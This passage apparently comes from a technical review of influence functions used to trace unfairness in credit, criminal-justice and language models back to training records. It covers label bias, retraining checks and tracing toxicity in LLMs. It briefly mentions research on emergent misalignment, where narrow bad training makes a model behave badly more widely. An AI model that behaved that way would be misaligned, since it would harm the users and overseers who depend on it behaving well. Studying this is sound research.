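The ranking also fits the household explanation poorly. Gopher's second pattern for Adult was divorced or separated women aged 45 or over, who have no husband's income to inflate their own. Deleting all the married records, about 47% of the data, removed almost the whole gap, yet the married group did not make the list. Pradhan and colleagues attribute its absence to low interestingness. But the share of the gap removed divided by the share of data deleted is about 2 for the married group (nearly 100%/47%) and only about 1.5 for the top pattern (12.0/7.9). The mismatch probably arises because Gopher ranks patterns by estimated effects, and the estimates for this model, a small neural network,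 were much too low.

### Accurate records that widen a gap

A record can widen a disparity without containing any error. The older men in the German data who had repaid their credit may have been good customers. Deleting their records narrows the gap between age groups, whether or not the labels are right, because the model is then trained on fewer older people labelled as good customers.

The stop-and-frisk data are different because something did go wrong. The top patterns consisted of black people whom officers had frisked and white people whom they had not. Pradhan and colleagues note that the police department's practices were unconstitutional. But the records may be accurate, since the officers did frisk the first group and not the second. The injustice was in the officers' conduct, so it would remain in an accurate database.

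A gap can also depend on the design of the prediction task. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult data with exact incomes and varied the cut-off for a "high" income from $6,000 to about $70,000. The usual cut-off of $50,000 is at the 76th percentile of income overall but at the 89th among women. Gaps in both demographic parity and equal opportunity varied substantially with the cut-off, although the recorded incomes stayed the same. A record's contribution to the gap can therefore change when an analyst chooses a different cut-off.

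Pradhan and colleagues say that Gopher's patterns may contain errors, and that exposing those errors may require other information, such as where the data came from. They are less cautious about Gopher's search for a single change to make to every record in a subgroup, and say that these updates reveal errors in particular features. But the update for the older women in the German data turned them into men under 45, which cut the gap by 42.0% without correcting any error in their records.

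One update to the stop-and-frisk data is more troubling, because it made the model fairer by removing evidence that officers had been lenient. The third pattern contained white people who were recorded as appearing to size up a victim but were not frisked. Pradhan and colleagues call this a clear case of discrimination. Gopher's update changed the records so that these people had not been sizing up a victim. This reduced the gap by 13.7%, compared with 8.2% for deleting the records.

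### Replacing a record instead of deleting it

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, developed a more general method called Concept Influence for Fairness. It estimates what would happen if the bank replaced a training record with a version that had a different label, feature or group. Replacing a record means deleting the old version and adding the new one, so the influence formula needs only one extra term:

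estimated change in M from replacing record i = ∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ).

As before, M is the disparity, H is the Hessian and gᵢ is the gradient of the record's loss. The new term, ĝᵢ, is the gradient for the new version. (Yao and Liu reverse the sign, so in their method a high score means that the replacement should narrow the gap.)

Labels are the simplest case because the method changes only the label. In the four credit-limit records, suppose again that (1, 0) was a prejudiced refusal and the proper limit was $1,000, while the $3,000 limit in (2, 3) was proper.

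| Change of label | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), which corrects the refusal | $900 | $1,000 |
| (2, 3) becomes (2, 1), which falsifies a proper limit | $900 | $500 |

A search for label changes that narrow the gap would select the falsification and not the correction. Yao and Liu's theoretical analysis contains a similar case. If some training labels for the better-off group are wrong, correcting them improves the model for that group and increases the difference in error rates between the groups. Their method would therefore tend to miss those errors.

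Changing a person's group is harder, because other parts of the record may have to change too. Yao and Liu use a generative model with two neural networks. To turn women's records into men's, one network rewrites the features in each record, and the other is trained to distinguish the rewritten records from those of real men. The first is trained to produce records that the second can't distinguish from real ones, with a penalty for moving them far from the originals. The existing prediction model then labels each rewritten record. The method changes features such as age or race in the same way.

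Yao and Liu tested the method on made-up data and three real datasets. They used logistic regression for COMPAS and Adult. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they used an image-recognition network to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive". They replaced the highest-scoring records, retrained the models and reported improvements in demographic parity, equal opportunity and a third measure that also compares false positive rates. On COMPAS, the balance between fairness and accuracy was similar to that of an established method that builds a fairness constraint into training.

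Changing labels worked well on the real data but not on the synthetic data, where all the labels were correct. Yao and Liu suspected that the real labels contained errors. To test this, they added random label errors to the synthetic data, and changing labels then became more effective. Label errors can therefore make the method work better, but the test doesn't show that they explain its success on Adult or COMPAS. Changing labels also produced the largest influence scores of any replacement, which Yao and Liu think is because it alters a record more abruptly.

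In another experiment they added many extra copies of high-income men's records to the Adult dataset, and the demographic parity gap grew from 16.1 to 42.6 percentage points. When they scored every record by the effect of changing its group, almost all the high-scoring records belonged to men. The method had correctly found the imbalance, but the copies were as accurate as the originals and widened the gap only because there were so many of them.

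### What does "if this applicant had been male" mean?

Yao and Liu introduce the change of group by asking how a woman's profile and the decision on her loan application would have differed had she been male. They state that their work is not causal inference. They use "counterfactual" only in the loose sense of "different from the actual world", because it is unclear whether the data could ever reveal the true causal answer. They had true counterfactual records only for the made-up data, because they had written the equations that generated it.

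An altered record from a generative model may not show what a person would have earned as the other sex. Suppose the women in a bank's files have incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and the men have $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. A generative model could learn to turn women's records into men's by adding $10,000 to each income, so a woman on $30,000 becomes a man on $40,000. If local employers pay women $10,000 less for the same work, she might well have earned $40,000 as a man. But if employers pay both sexes equally, and the men in the files earn more because the bank advertises in a trade magazine read by well-paid men, she would still have earned $30,000. The files are the same in both cases, so the model produces the same altered record.

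The new label is supposed to represent the decision the applicant would have received as a man, but it comes from the model whose fairness is in question. If that model gives too much credit for features common among men, the rewritten record will receive too favourable a label, and retraining will treat that label as correct.

With photographs, the generated images differed too little from the originals to make the model fairer, so Yao and Liu instead used the most similar real photograph from the other group. The "male version" of a woman in the training set was therefore a photograph of someone else.

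The score therefore estimates only how the gap would change if a typical man's record, labelled by the current model, replaced this woman's record in the training set. An analyst can check the estimate by retraining the model, and a bank can use it to help rebalance its data. But it doesn't show what would have happened to the woman if she had been a man. That would be true even if everyone agreed that it makes sense to vary a person's sex and keep the person the same, which is disputed.

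### Flipping labels until one person's prediction changes

An applicant the bank has refused may care less about the gap between groups than about whether a biased label affected her own case. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a small set of training labels that, if altered, would change one person's prediction. They call the altered training set a counterfactual dataset.

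To decide which labels to flip, Kim and colleagues first treat the model as a linear regression. Its prediction for a person is then a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ zᵢyᵢ, and the labels with the largest weights matter most. In the credit-limit example, a customer with x = 1 gets a predicted limit of (1×1 + 2×1 + 2×3 + 1×0)/10 = 0.9. The label of (2, 3) has a weight of 0.2, so raising it by $1,000 would raise this customer's limit by $200. They combine this ranking with one based on how many artificial neurons are active for both the training example and the person. They then flip the highest-ranked labels, retrain the neural network and check whether the prediction has changed. If it hasn't, they try other flips, up to a fixed limit.

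They tested 1,113 people from seven datasets, using small neural networks. The last column shows how many predictions changed when they chose the labels at random instead.

| Dataset | Training labels | Most flips allowed | People tested | Predictions changed | With random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 389 | 1 | 121 | 20 | 13 |
| German Credit | 600 | 1 | 182 | 38 | 17 |
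| COMPAS | 3,702 | 4 | 200 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 18,000 | 18 | 200 | 18 | 5 |
| Bank marketing | 18,292 | 19 | 200 | 24 | 9 |
| Adult | 27,132 | 28 | 200 | 44 | 15 |

The method changed 174 predictions, or about 16%. On the three smallest datasets, where Kim and colleagues could try every permitted flip, it found 61 of the 65 cases in which a single flip was enough to change the prediction. For seven people in the Adult dataset, its first attempt succeeded by flipping one of 27,132 labels. Four versions of influence functions were too slow for the task, taking from almost one hour to 70 hours per person on the Student data.

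These results show that some predictions depend on very few labels, which is a good reason for a bank not to treat those predictions as firm. The results are weaker evidence of bias, since random flips changed 70 predictions and part of the effect is therefore general instability. Kim and colleagues also fixed the random choices made during training, which ensures that the flips caused the changes but does not show how many of the same predictions would have changed if only those random choices had varied.

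The procedure never checks whether a flipped label was wrong. A rule determines which labels are treated as suspect, for example those of people in the same protected group with a similar outcome. Kim and colleagues wrote these rules by hand for their experiments, and say that choosing them for a real audit requires social science expertise.

The method can still give an auditor a starting point. In one COMPAS case, it changed the prediction for a defendant by flipping two labels, one of which belonged to an earlier defendant with identical recorded features. An auditor could check whether that earlier defendant actually reoffended.

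### Searching for wrong labels

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tried to find wrong labels directly. They used pictures of handwritten fours and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours. They then trained a small neural network and scored each training picture by its average influence on the loss for the test pictures that the network got wrong. A high score meant that the training picture had made those mistakes worse.

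At a suitable threshold, they caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.40% of the correct ones. With about 1,190 wrong labels and 10,600 correct ones, that would mean flagging roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, so someone checking the flagged pictures would seldom find a correct label.

The second dataset was CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The network had to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. Images with wrong labels again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled images. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. Chance would give fewer than two on average, so this case is only slight evidence. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that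 the network may not have learned the complex structures in the X-rays, and that approximating the influence from its last layer alone may have made the scores less reliable. They leave open whether the method works on more complex real-world data.

Neither experiment had a protected attribute. The nines stood in for a disadvantaged group because their labels had more errors. The scores also measured harm to accuracy, not to fairness. The experiments therefore show that influence functions can find some wrong labels, but not that those labels would explain a disparity.

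### Why planted errors are easier to find

Researchers plant errors so that they know which labels are wrong and can count how many a method finds. Yao and Liu changed between 15% and 55% of the labels in the Adult dataset, depending on a person's sex and original label. The demographic parity gap rose from 16.1 to 49.6 percentage points, and their method flagged the changed labels much more precisely than chance. Pradhan and colleagues added false records designed to make a model unfair. A standard outlier detector found none of them, but when the researchers grouped similar records and ranked the groups by influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the false records.

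Real label bias is harder to detect than the wrong labels in these tests. A relabelled nine still looks like a nine, and 80% of the nines kept their correct labels, so the network could learn what a nine looks like and the wrong labels stood out. A loan file doesn't show its correct label in this way, because two people with the same income, debts and job may behave differently. A recorded default that seems surprising may therefore be genuine.

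Real errors may also follow a rule. Suppose again that staff recorded defaults after 30 days for group 0 and after 90 for everyone else. Every group 0 borrower who was 30 to 90 days late would have the wrong label, and the group would have no correctly labelled borrowers like them for comparison.

A bank's test data would probably have the same fault as its training data, because both normally come from the same staff. Jørgensen and colleagues changed labels only in the training data, so the network's mistakes showed up against the correct test labels. If a bank's model had learned the stricter rule for group 0, its predictions would match the test labels, and the files it learned the rule from would seem to improve its accuracy.

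Better scoring can't solve this. Suppose two banks have identical files, in which 30 of every 100 group 0 borrowers are marked as having defaulted. At the first bank, all 30 were at least 90 days late. At the second, 10 were only 30 days late, but staff applied the stricter rule. Any method that uses only the files must give both banks the same scores, although only the second has label bias.

The second bank could find its error if its payment system still holds the dates of missed payments. Staff could apply the 90-day rule to every borrower and compare the results with the recorded labels, perhaps starting with the files with the highest influence. They could not do this for people the bank refused, because those people had no loan to repay.

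## How accurate are estimates of what removing data would do?

The influence formula gives an accurate estimate of what deleting files and retraining would do only under four conditions:

- The loss is smooth enough to have the first and second derivatives that the formula uses.
- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point.
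- Training has reached that point.
- Deleting the records changes the parameters only slightly.

Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights meets the first two conditions, and standard software can meet the third. The fourth usually holds for one file among thousands but can fail for a large group. Deep neural networks normally break the second condition, because many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well. They often break the third as well, since developers stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting. Some also break the first, because a common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, puts kinks in the loss.

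### When a model has no single best fit

Even a linear model can lack a single best fit. Suppose the four credit-limit records give each customer's income twice, once as the customer stated it (x) and once as staff verified it (v), and the two figures are always equal. The model predicts a limit of ax + bv. Training fixes the sum a + b at 0.9, but any split between a and b fits equally well. The Hessian then has no inverse, so the influence formula cannot be applied.

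Gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its error, changes a and b by equal amounts here, so their starting values determine the split between them. Suppose that among new applicants, group 1 averages 2 for both stated and verified income, while group 0 averages 1 for stated income and 0.5 for verified income. The gap between the groups' average limits is then a + 1.5b.

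| Starting values (a, b) | Gap with all four records | Gap without (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | $900 | $400 |
| (0, 0.9) | $1,350 | $850 |

Deleting the record narrows the gap by $500 if an analyst uses the same start, whichever it is, to train with and without the record. If the analyst trains with the record from the first start and without it from the second, the gap narrows by only $50. If the analyst swaps the starts, it narrows by $950.

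To make the Hessian invertible, researchers usually add a small positive number to its diagonal, which they call damping. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, point out that with too little damping the inverse may still not exist, and with too much the formula loses its information about curvature. They drop the Hessian and multiply the two gradients directly, which for demographic parity gives the score ∇Mᵀgᵢ.

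Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on 200 points, 20 of which had wrong labels. The influence scores of the wrongly labelled points overlapped with those of the other points, while a simpler score separated the two groups clearly. With logistic regression, the two methods agreed almost perfectly. They recommend the simpler score for telling helpful records from harmful ones, but say it may not give the size of the effect.

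### Tests on deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on image and flower datasets. It measured agreement using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

On the flower data, the network was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing data was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test picture that each network predicted worst was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. For the 2,600-parameter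 network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test picture, and it was much lower for training examples with modest scores than for the highest-scoring ones.

They then tried ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and found correlations below 0.15. But the retraining was unreliable. When they trained the original model for two more passes through all the photographs, deleting nothing, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of deleting a single photograph. We therefore can't tell from a low correlation whether the estimate or the comparison is at fault. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that unstable checking procedures may explain the poor results better than non-convex losses do.

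### Groups of records

An auditor usually wants to know about a group of records, such as one branch's files. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested estimates of the effect of removing groups, using logistic regression models on five datasets, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). For each dataset they built 1,700 groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and tried to make the estimates fail by choosing records that resembled one another or had similar influence.

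The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. They were much less accurate about the size of the effect, which they usually understated. In the four-record example, the real change was five times the estimate. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, so good rankings are not guaranteed on other datasets.

With logistic regression, a bank can reasonably use influence estimates to decide which branch to investigate first, but it should not report that the branch accounts for 30% of the gap without retraining the model. Gopher's large underestimates for a small neural network on the Adult dataset suggest that neural networks require even more caution.

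Koh and colleagues also studied a medical text dataset labelled by automatic rules. A rule's influence was related to how many examples it had labelled but not to how accurate it was. Likewise, a branch could have a large influence on a model just because it handled many customers.

### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

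1. Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while influence functions look for a solution near the existing ones.
2. Damping holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
3. If the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
5. The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

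The last two are errors in the calculation, and for most of the networks they were at least ten times smaller than the first three. The first three arise because the formula describes a different change to the model. Bae and colleagues define that change as finding the parameters θ that minimise

D(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term, D(θ), measures how far the predictions on the training data move from those of the existing model. The second term rewards the model for predicting record i badly, which cancels that record's share of the training loss. The third, the damping term, penalises moving far from the existing parameters θ̂. The solution, called the proximal Bregman response function, is the existing model after a small edit meant to remove the effect of record i and leave everything else as it was.

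Researchers trained five networks on handwritten digits, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Training continued | Cautious edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
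| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, the figures in the first two columns are imprecise, but the contrast with the last column is very large. (The estimates were less good at ranking the examples: for LeNet, the rank correlation with the cautious edit was only 0.52.)

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, and that the answers are still useful for finding mislabelled examples. That is fair if the bank only wants a list of files for staff to check by hand. If it plans to delete the files and retrain, or to tell a regulator what the model would have done without them, the relevant results are in the first column, where the estimates did badly. Some later research measures accuracy against the cautious edit. *Groups Don't Move as One*, for example, compares its estimates for groups of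 records with the edited model, so good results there are not evidence that the estimates predict the effect of retraining.

### Two training runs on the same data

Training a neural network twice on the same files produces two different models, because the software usually sets the starting parameters at random and shuffles the data into random batches. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that there is therefore no single "model without record i" for an estimate to match, and that estimates should instead target the change in the distribution of models that training could produce.

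Suppose the gap in loan rates varies between the bank's training runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and deleting one file lowers the average gap by 0.01 points. To measure that change with a standard error of 0.005 points, the bank would need about 80,000 runs with the file and 80,000 without it. If it compared one run with the file to one without it, even a perfect estimate would have a correlation close to zero with the observed change.

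In an experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that predictions of what deleting a single example would do had almost no correlation with the actual results in individual runs, but the predicted and actual averages over many runs correlated very well. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy".

A mathematical result also suggests that influence functions can work without convexity. Unrolled differentiation, a method that needs more computation, follows the effect of one example's weight through every step of training. With long enough training and shrinking steps, its result provably converges to the influence-function estimate, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes, among other things, that training settles at a local minimum, but it allows the loss to have many such minima. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete,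 the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training.

Much of the poor agreement that Basu and colleagues found could therefore come from noise in the retraining rather than error in the estimates. But the averaging experiment used unrolled differentiation, so it only indirectly supports the formula that takes less computation. An accurate average also may not be what an applicant needs, because the bank uses one model, and a file that widens the gap by 2 points on average may have narrowed it in the run that produced that model.

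Fixing the random choices doesn't fully solve the problem, because deleting one record can shift later records into different batches, and small differences early in training can grow until the two runs produce quite different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues got better results by averaging scores across ten models. When they removed 5,000 training images from a standard collection to improve a classifier's accuracy, choosing the images by these averages raised accuracy more than using a single model's scores.

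Deleting data can also change how much the results vary. In a simple regression, removing a single point barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions much less certain. A bank that looked only at the average gap between the two groups would miss a file with this effect, even though deleting it could make the next model's treatment of those groups much harder to predict.

### Evidence from fairness and unlearning

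Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, tested whether the choice of curvature matrix affects fairness results. They replaced the Hessian with an approximate Fisher matrix, which leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's own curvature. This matrix is faster to compute and has no negative eigenvalues, which removes one cause of unstable estimates.

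They trained small neural networks on Adult, on the crime data and on a set of medical insurance costs. They scored each training record by its effect on a fairness measure, then adjusted the parameters to approximate removing every record that made the measure worse. The Hessian and Fisher versions both improved fairness without much loss of performance, and the Fisher version was consistently faster. They had hand-tuned one setting in the software that approximates the inverse so that both versions worked well. When they changed that setting, only the Fisher version still improved fairness reliably. A bank that used the Hessian version with a poor setting might wrongly conclude that its files had little to do with the gap.

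The experiment is weaker evidence about what deleting the records would do, because Lev and Wilson did not retrain without them, and they measured fairness on the same training data they had used to compute the scores. They also prove a bound on the error of the fairness estimate, but the proof assumes strong convexity, which their networks lack.

*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) compares a machine unlearning method with actual retraining. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The method alters training images in directions computed from influence functions, and was tested on making an image classifier forget 5,000 random images. It failed in all three trials, each with a different random seed. In one trial, a model retrained without the images classified 94.6% of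 them correctly, while the best version of the method still classified 100% correctly. The same procedure without the altered images came about as close to the retrained model as the full method did.

Wu and colleagues also found two faults in the published software. It computed the changes on randomly cropped and flipped images but applied them to the originals, and its changes to the labels were too small for the computer's number format to register. The method failed even after they corrected the images. The study did not measure fairness, and they limit their conclusion to the deletion of random examples. Still, these faults are a good reason to test an influence-based edit against real retraining, since the software may not carry out the calculation described in the paper.

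### Checking a flagged set by retraining

Suppose the bank has scored 100,000 files and flagged the 1,000 that seem to widen the gap most. Before seeing any results, staff choose the disparity measure, preferably one based on actual decisions, and set aside a group of test applicants. They must not use these applicants to compute the scores, decide how many files to delete or tune the model. Staff flagged the files because deleting them should narrow the gap among the people used for scoring, but part of that effect may come from chance features of those people. If the gap also narrows among the test applicants, those chance features can't be the reason.

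Next, the bank trains ten models on all the files and ten without the flagged ones, using the same ten random seeds for both sets. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training.) Errors in the influence formula can't affect this comparison because every model is actually trained. Using ten seeds also keeps the result from depending on a single run. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes a stricter design for testing a single training example. The two runs in each pair differ only in one row of one batch, so every other example keeps its place. The study repeats each of its four conditions with eight seeds.

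The bank also needs to delete other files for comparison. Here is a made-up set of results, averaged over ten runs.

| Files deleted | Gap in loan rates |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 points |
| 1,000 at random | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 at random, with the same mix of groups and labels as the flagged files | 8.5 points |
| The 1,000 flagged files | 7.5 points |

The second row rules out the possibility that training on fewer files narrows the gap by itself. Chhabra and colleagues used the same control. The third row tests whether the gap narrows because deleting the flagged files changes the proportions of each group and label in the training data, as it would if most of those files belong to group 1 borrowers who repaid. In this example, most of the fall comes from those proportions. Deleting almost any files with the same mix would have had a similar effect, so staff who searched the flagged files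 for errors would probably be wasting their time.

The last difference, of 1 point, could come from what the flagged files contain. But if the gap again varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the runs are independent, the difference between the averages of two sets of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The bank would need more runs to be confident in the difference. It should also draw a new random set for each run, in case one set is unusual. And it should report each group's loan rate as well as the gap, in case the gap narrowed only because group 1 got fewer loans.

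Even a perfect method, which gave the exact distribution of gaps for any set of files the bank might delete, would only compare models that the bank could train from its existing files. Imagine that an officer charged a group 0 borrower twice the usual interest rate, and she defaulted because she couldn't afford the repayments. Her label is accurate, and the perfect method gives the exact effect of deleting her file. But if the officer had charged her the usual rate, her file would still exist, and it might well record that she repaid. To find out whether she would have repaid, the bank has to know how interest rates affect repayment, which it can't learn by retraining its model.

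## Can a language model's biased output be traced to documents it was trained on?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Influence functions apply to it in principle, because it also has training examples, parameters and a loss. But its training examples are web pages, books and code, which have no income field or repayment label. Instead, each token is in effect the label for the text before it.

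Language models are also trained on far more examples. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, count about 1.26 billion different documents in the training data of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. Developers first pretrain a model on general text, then post-train it on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers. A biased output could come from any of these stages.

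### Turning a biased output into a number

An influence score needs a quantity M to measure, and a language model can write anything, so an analyst has to choose one. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, use pairs of sentences that differ only in a stereotyped word. One pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" people or of "diligent" people. Their measure is

LPD = average over all pairs of [log P(stereotyped sentence) − log P(other sentence)],

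where log P is the log-probability the model gives a sentence, divided by the sentence's length. Suppose both sentences have ten tokens, the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 and "diligent" 0.001, and the other words are equally likely in both. The difference for that pair is log(2)/10, or about 0.07.

This quantity changes smoothly with the parameters, so it can serve as M. Another common score, the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, has the same problem as yes-or-no loan decisions. If the difference for the Italian pair fell from 0.07 to 0.01, the percentage would stay the same.

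The result also depends on which test sentences are used. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from the discussion site Reddit, using two standard collections of sentence pairs. Removing Reddit raised the racial bias score on one collection and lowered it on the other. An auditor could therefore conclude that Reddit text increases racial bias or reduces it, depending on the collection.

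### Making the calculation affordable

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored all the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. The data came from C4, a collection of web text, and contained over 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The gradient for one passage has about 8 billion numbers, so storing every gradient at four bytes per number would take almost 12 million terabytes.

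The TrackStar method compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products that the scores depend on. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes and can be reused for every question about the model.

The Hessian is an even bigger problem, because it would have 64 quintillion entries. TrackStar replaces it with a much smaller matrix built from the compressed gradients, and sets most of that matrix to zero. Another approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about two million.

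Scoring training data is still slow. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report in *IF-GUIDE* that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC and a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one high-end processor. At that rate, scoring the six trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data would take about 100 years. Coalson, Bae and colleagues cut the 145 hours to 7.5 by using faster arithmetic and computing the scores on a smaller model.

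TrackStar also scales every compressed gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest. The score then measures only how closely two gradients point in the same direction. It can rank passages, but it no longer estimates how much an output would change, so it doesn't measure a passage's share of a bias.

### Influential passages may not state the answer

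Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 factual questions, such as which country a college is in. They retrieved ten passages from C4 for each question and compared the results with those of BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, and Gecko, which finds text with a similar meaning.

They measured how high the first passage stating the fact appeared in the list. A question scores 1 if that passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. They also measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage.

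| Method | Average rank score | Questions with the fact in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the model. Part of TrackStar's lead in the last column is expected, because a training step moves the parameters along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar compares these gradients. The test also only trains the finished model further on the passages, because retraining it without them would have taken far too much compute.

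A method that works on a small problem can also fail at this scale. TRAK, which Jain and colleagues used to select photographs, had a rank score of 0.401 when picking out the right sentences from a few hundred, but only 0.001 when searching 19.6 million.

Some of the influential passages were noise, but others had an understandable connection to the answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes guesses from associations, such as those between names and nationalities. It could produce stereotyped answers in the same way. Someone searching the training data for prejudiced statements would miss a passage like this because it contains nothing objectionable.

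### From toxic documents to toxic tokens

Coalson and colleagues tried to find the training text that makes a model toxic, meaning likely to produce insults, threats and similar language. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They scored each training example by its average influence on a set of toxic completions, deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch.

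Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but the model also became 13% less accurate at a word-prediction task. Coalson and colleagues conclude that standard influence functions are ineffective at finding harmful training records. High-scoring documents often contained many ordinary words, and a single score for a long document can hide one toxic sentence.

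Their remedy, IF-Guide, changes several things:

- It subtracts a token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones.
- It scores each token separately, and gives priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens.
- It selects at most 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the high-scoring ones.
- It trains the model to give the selected tokens a low probability, instead of deleting them.

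The table shows the results for a model with a billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 completions and checked whether at least one was toxic.

| Training | Prompts with a toxic completion | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| Without documents that a toxicity classifier flagged | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 46.4% |

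This is a large reduction in toxicity for a moderate loss of accuracy. The reduction is weaker evidence of where the toxicity came from, because IF-Guide both selects tokens and trains the model to avoid them. Penalising a good sample of toxic words could teach a model to avoid toxic language in general, even if those words had contributed little to the original problem. One of Coalson and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated toxic from non-toxic prompts, and shifting the activity in the opposite direction made the IF-Guide model produce toxic text for every prompt. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to suppress toxicity.

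Toxicity is also different from a disparity between groups, and a model can have either without the other. For example, it could insult every group equally, or it could politely call every doctor "he". IF-Guide also did well on a measure of implicit toxicity, which covers stereotyping, but that measure scores each text separately and does not compare groups.

The same caution applies to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attribution methods. Its "toxicity/bias filtering" task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. No method did best on all the benchmark's tasks, and on this one the methods did much worse when the ordinary data included safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests.

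### Tracing concepts and kinds of text

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) represents a behaviour as a direction inside the model rather than by a handful of test sentences, which define it narrowly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Each list is a point in a space where some directions correspond to recognisable concepts. An analyst can find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict whether the concept is present. The method then scores each training example by its effect on the model's activity along that direction.

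Kowal and colleagues tested the method on real post-training data and on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly more widely. The method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions, and a simplified version based on probes was more than ten times faster. Anyone applying it to bias would have to choose the direction carefully, because a probe that detects whether a text is about a woman would probably give high scores to many texts about women, whether or not those texts made the model treat women worse.

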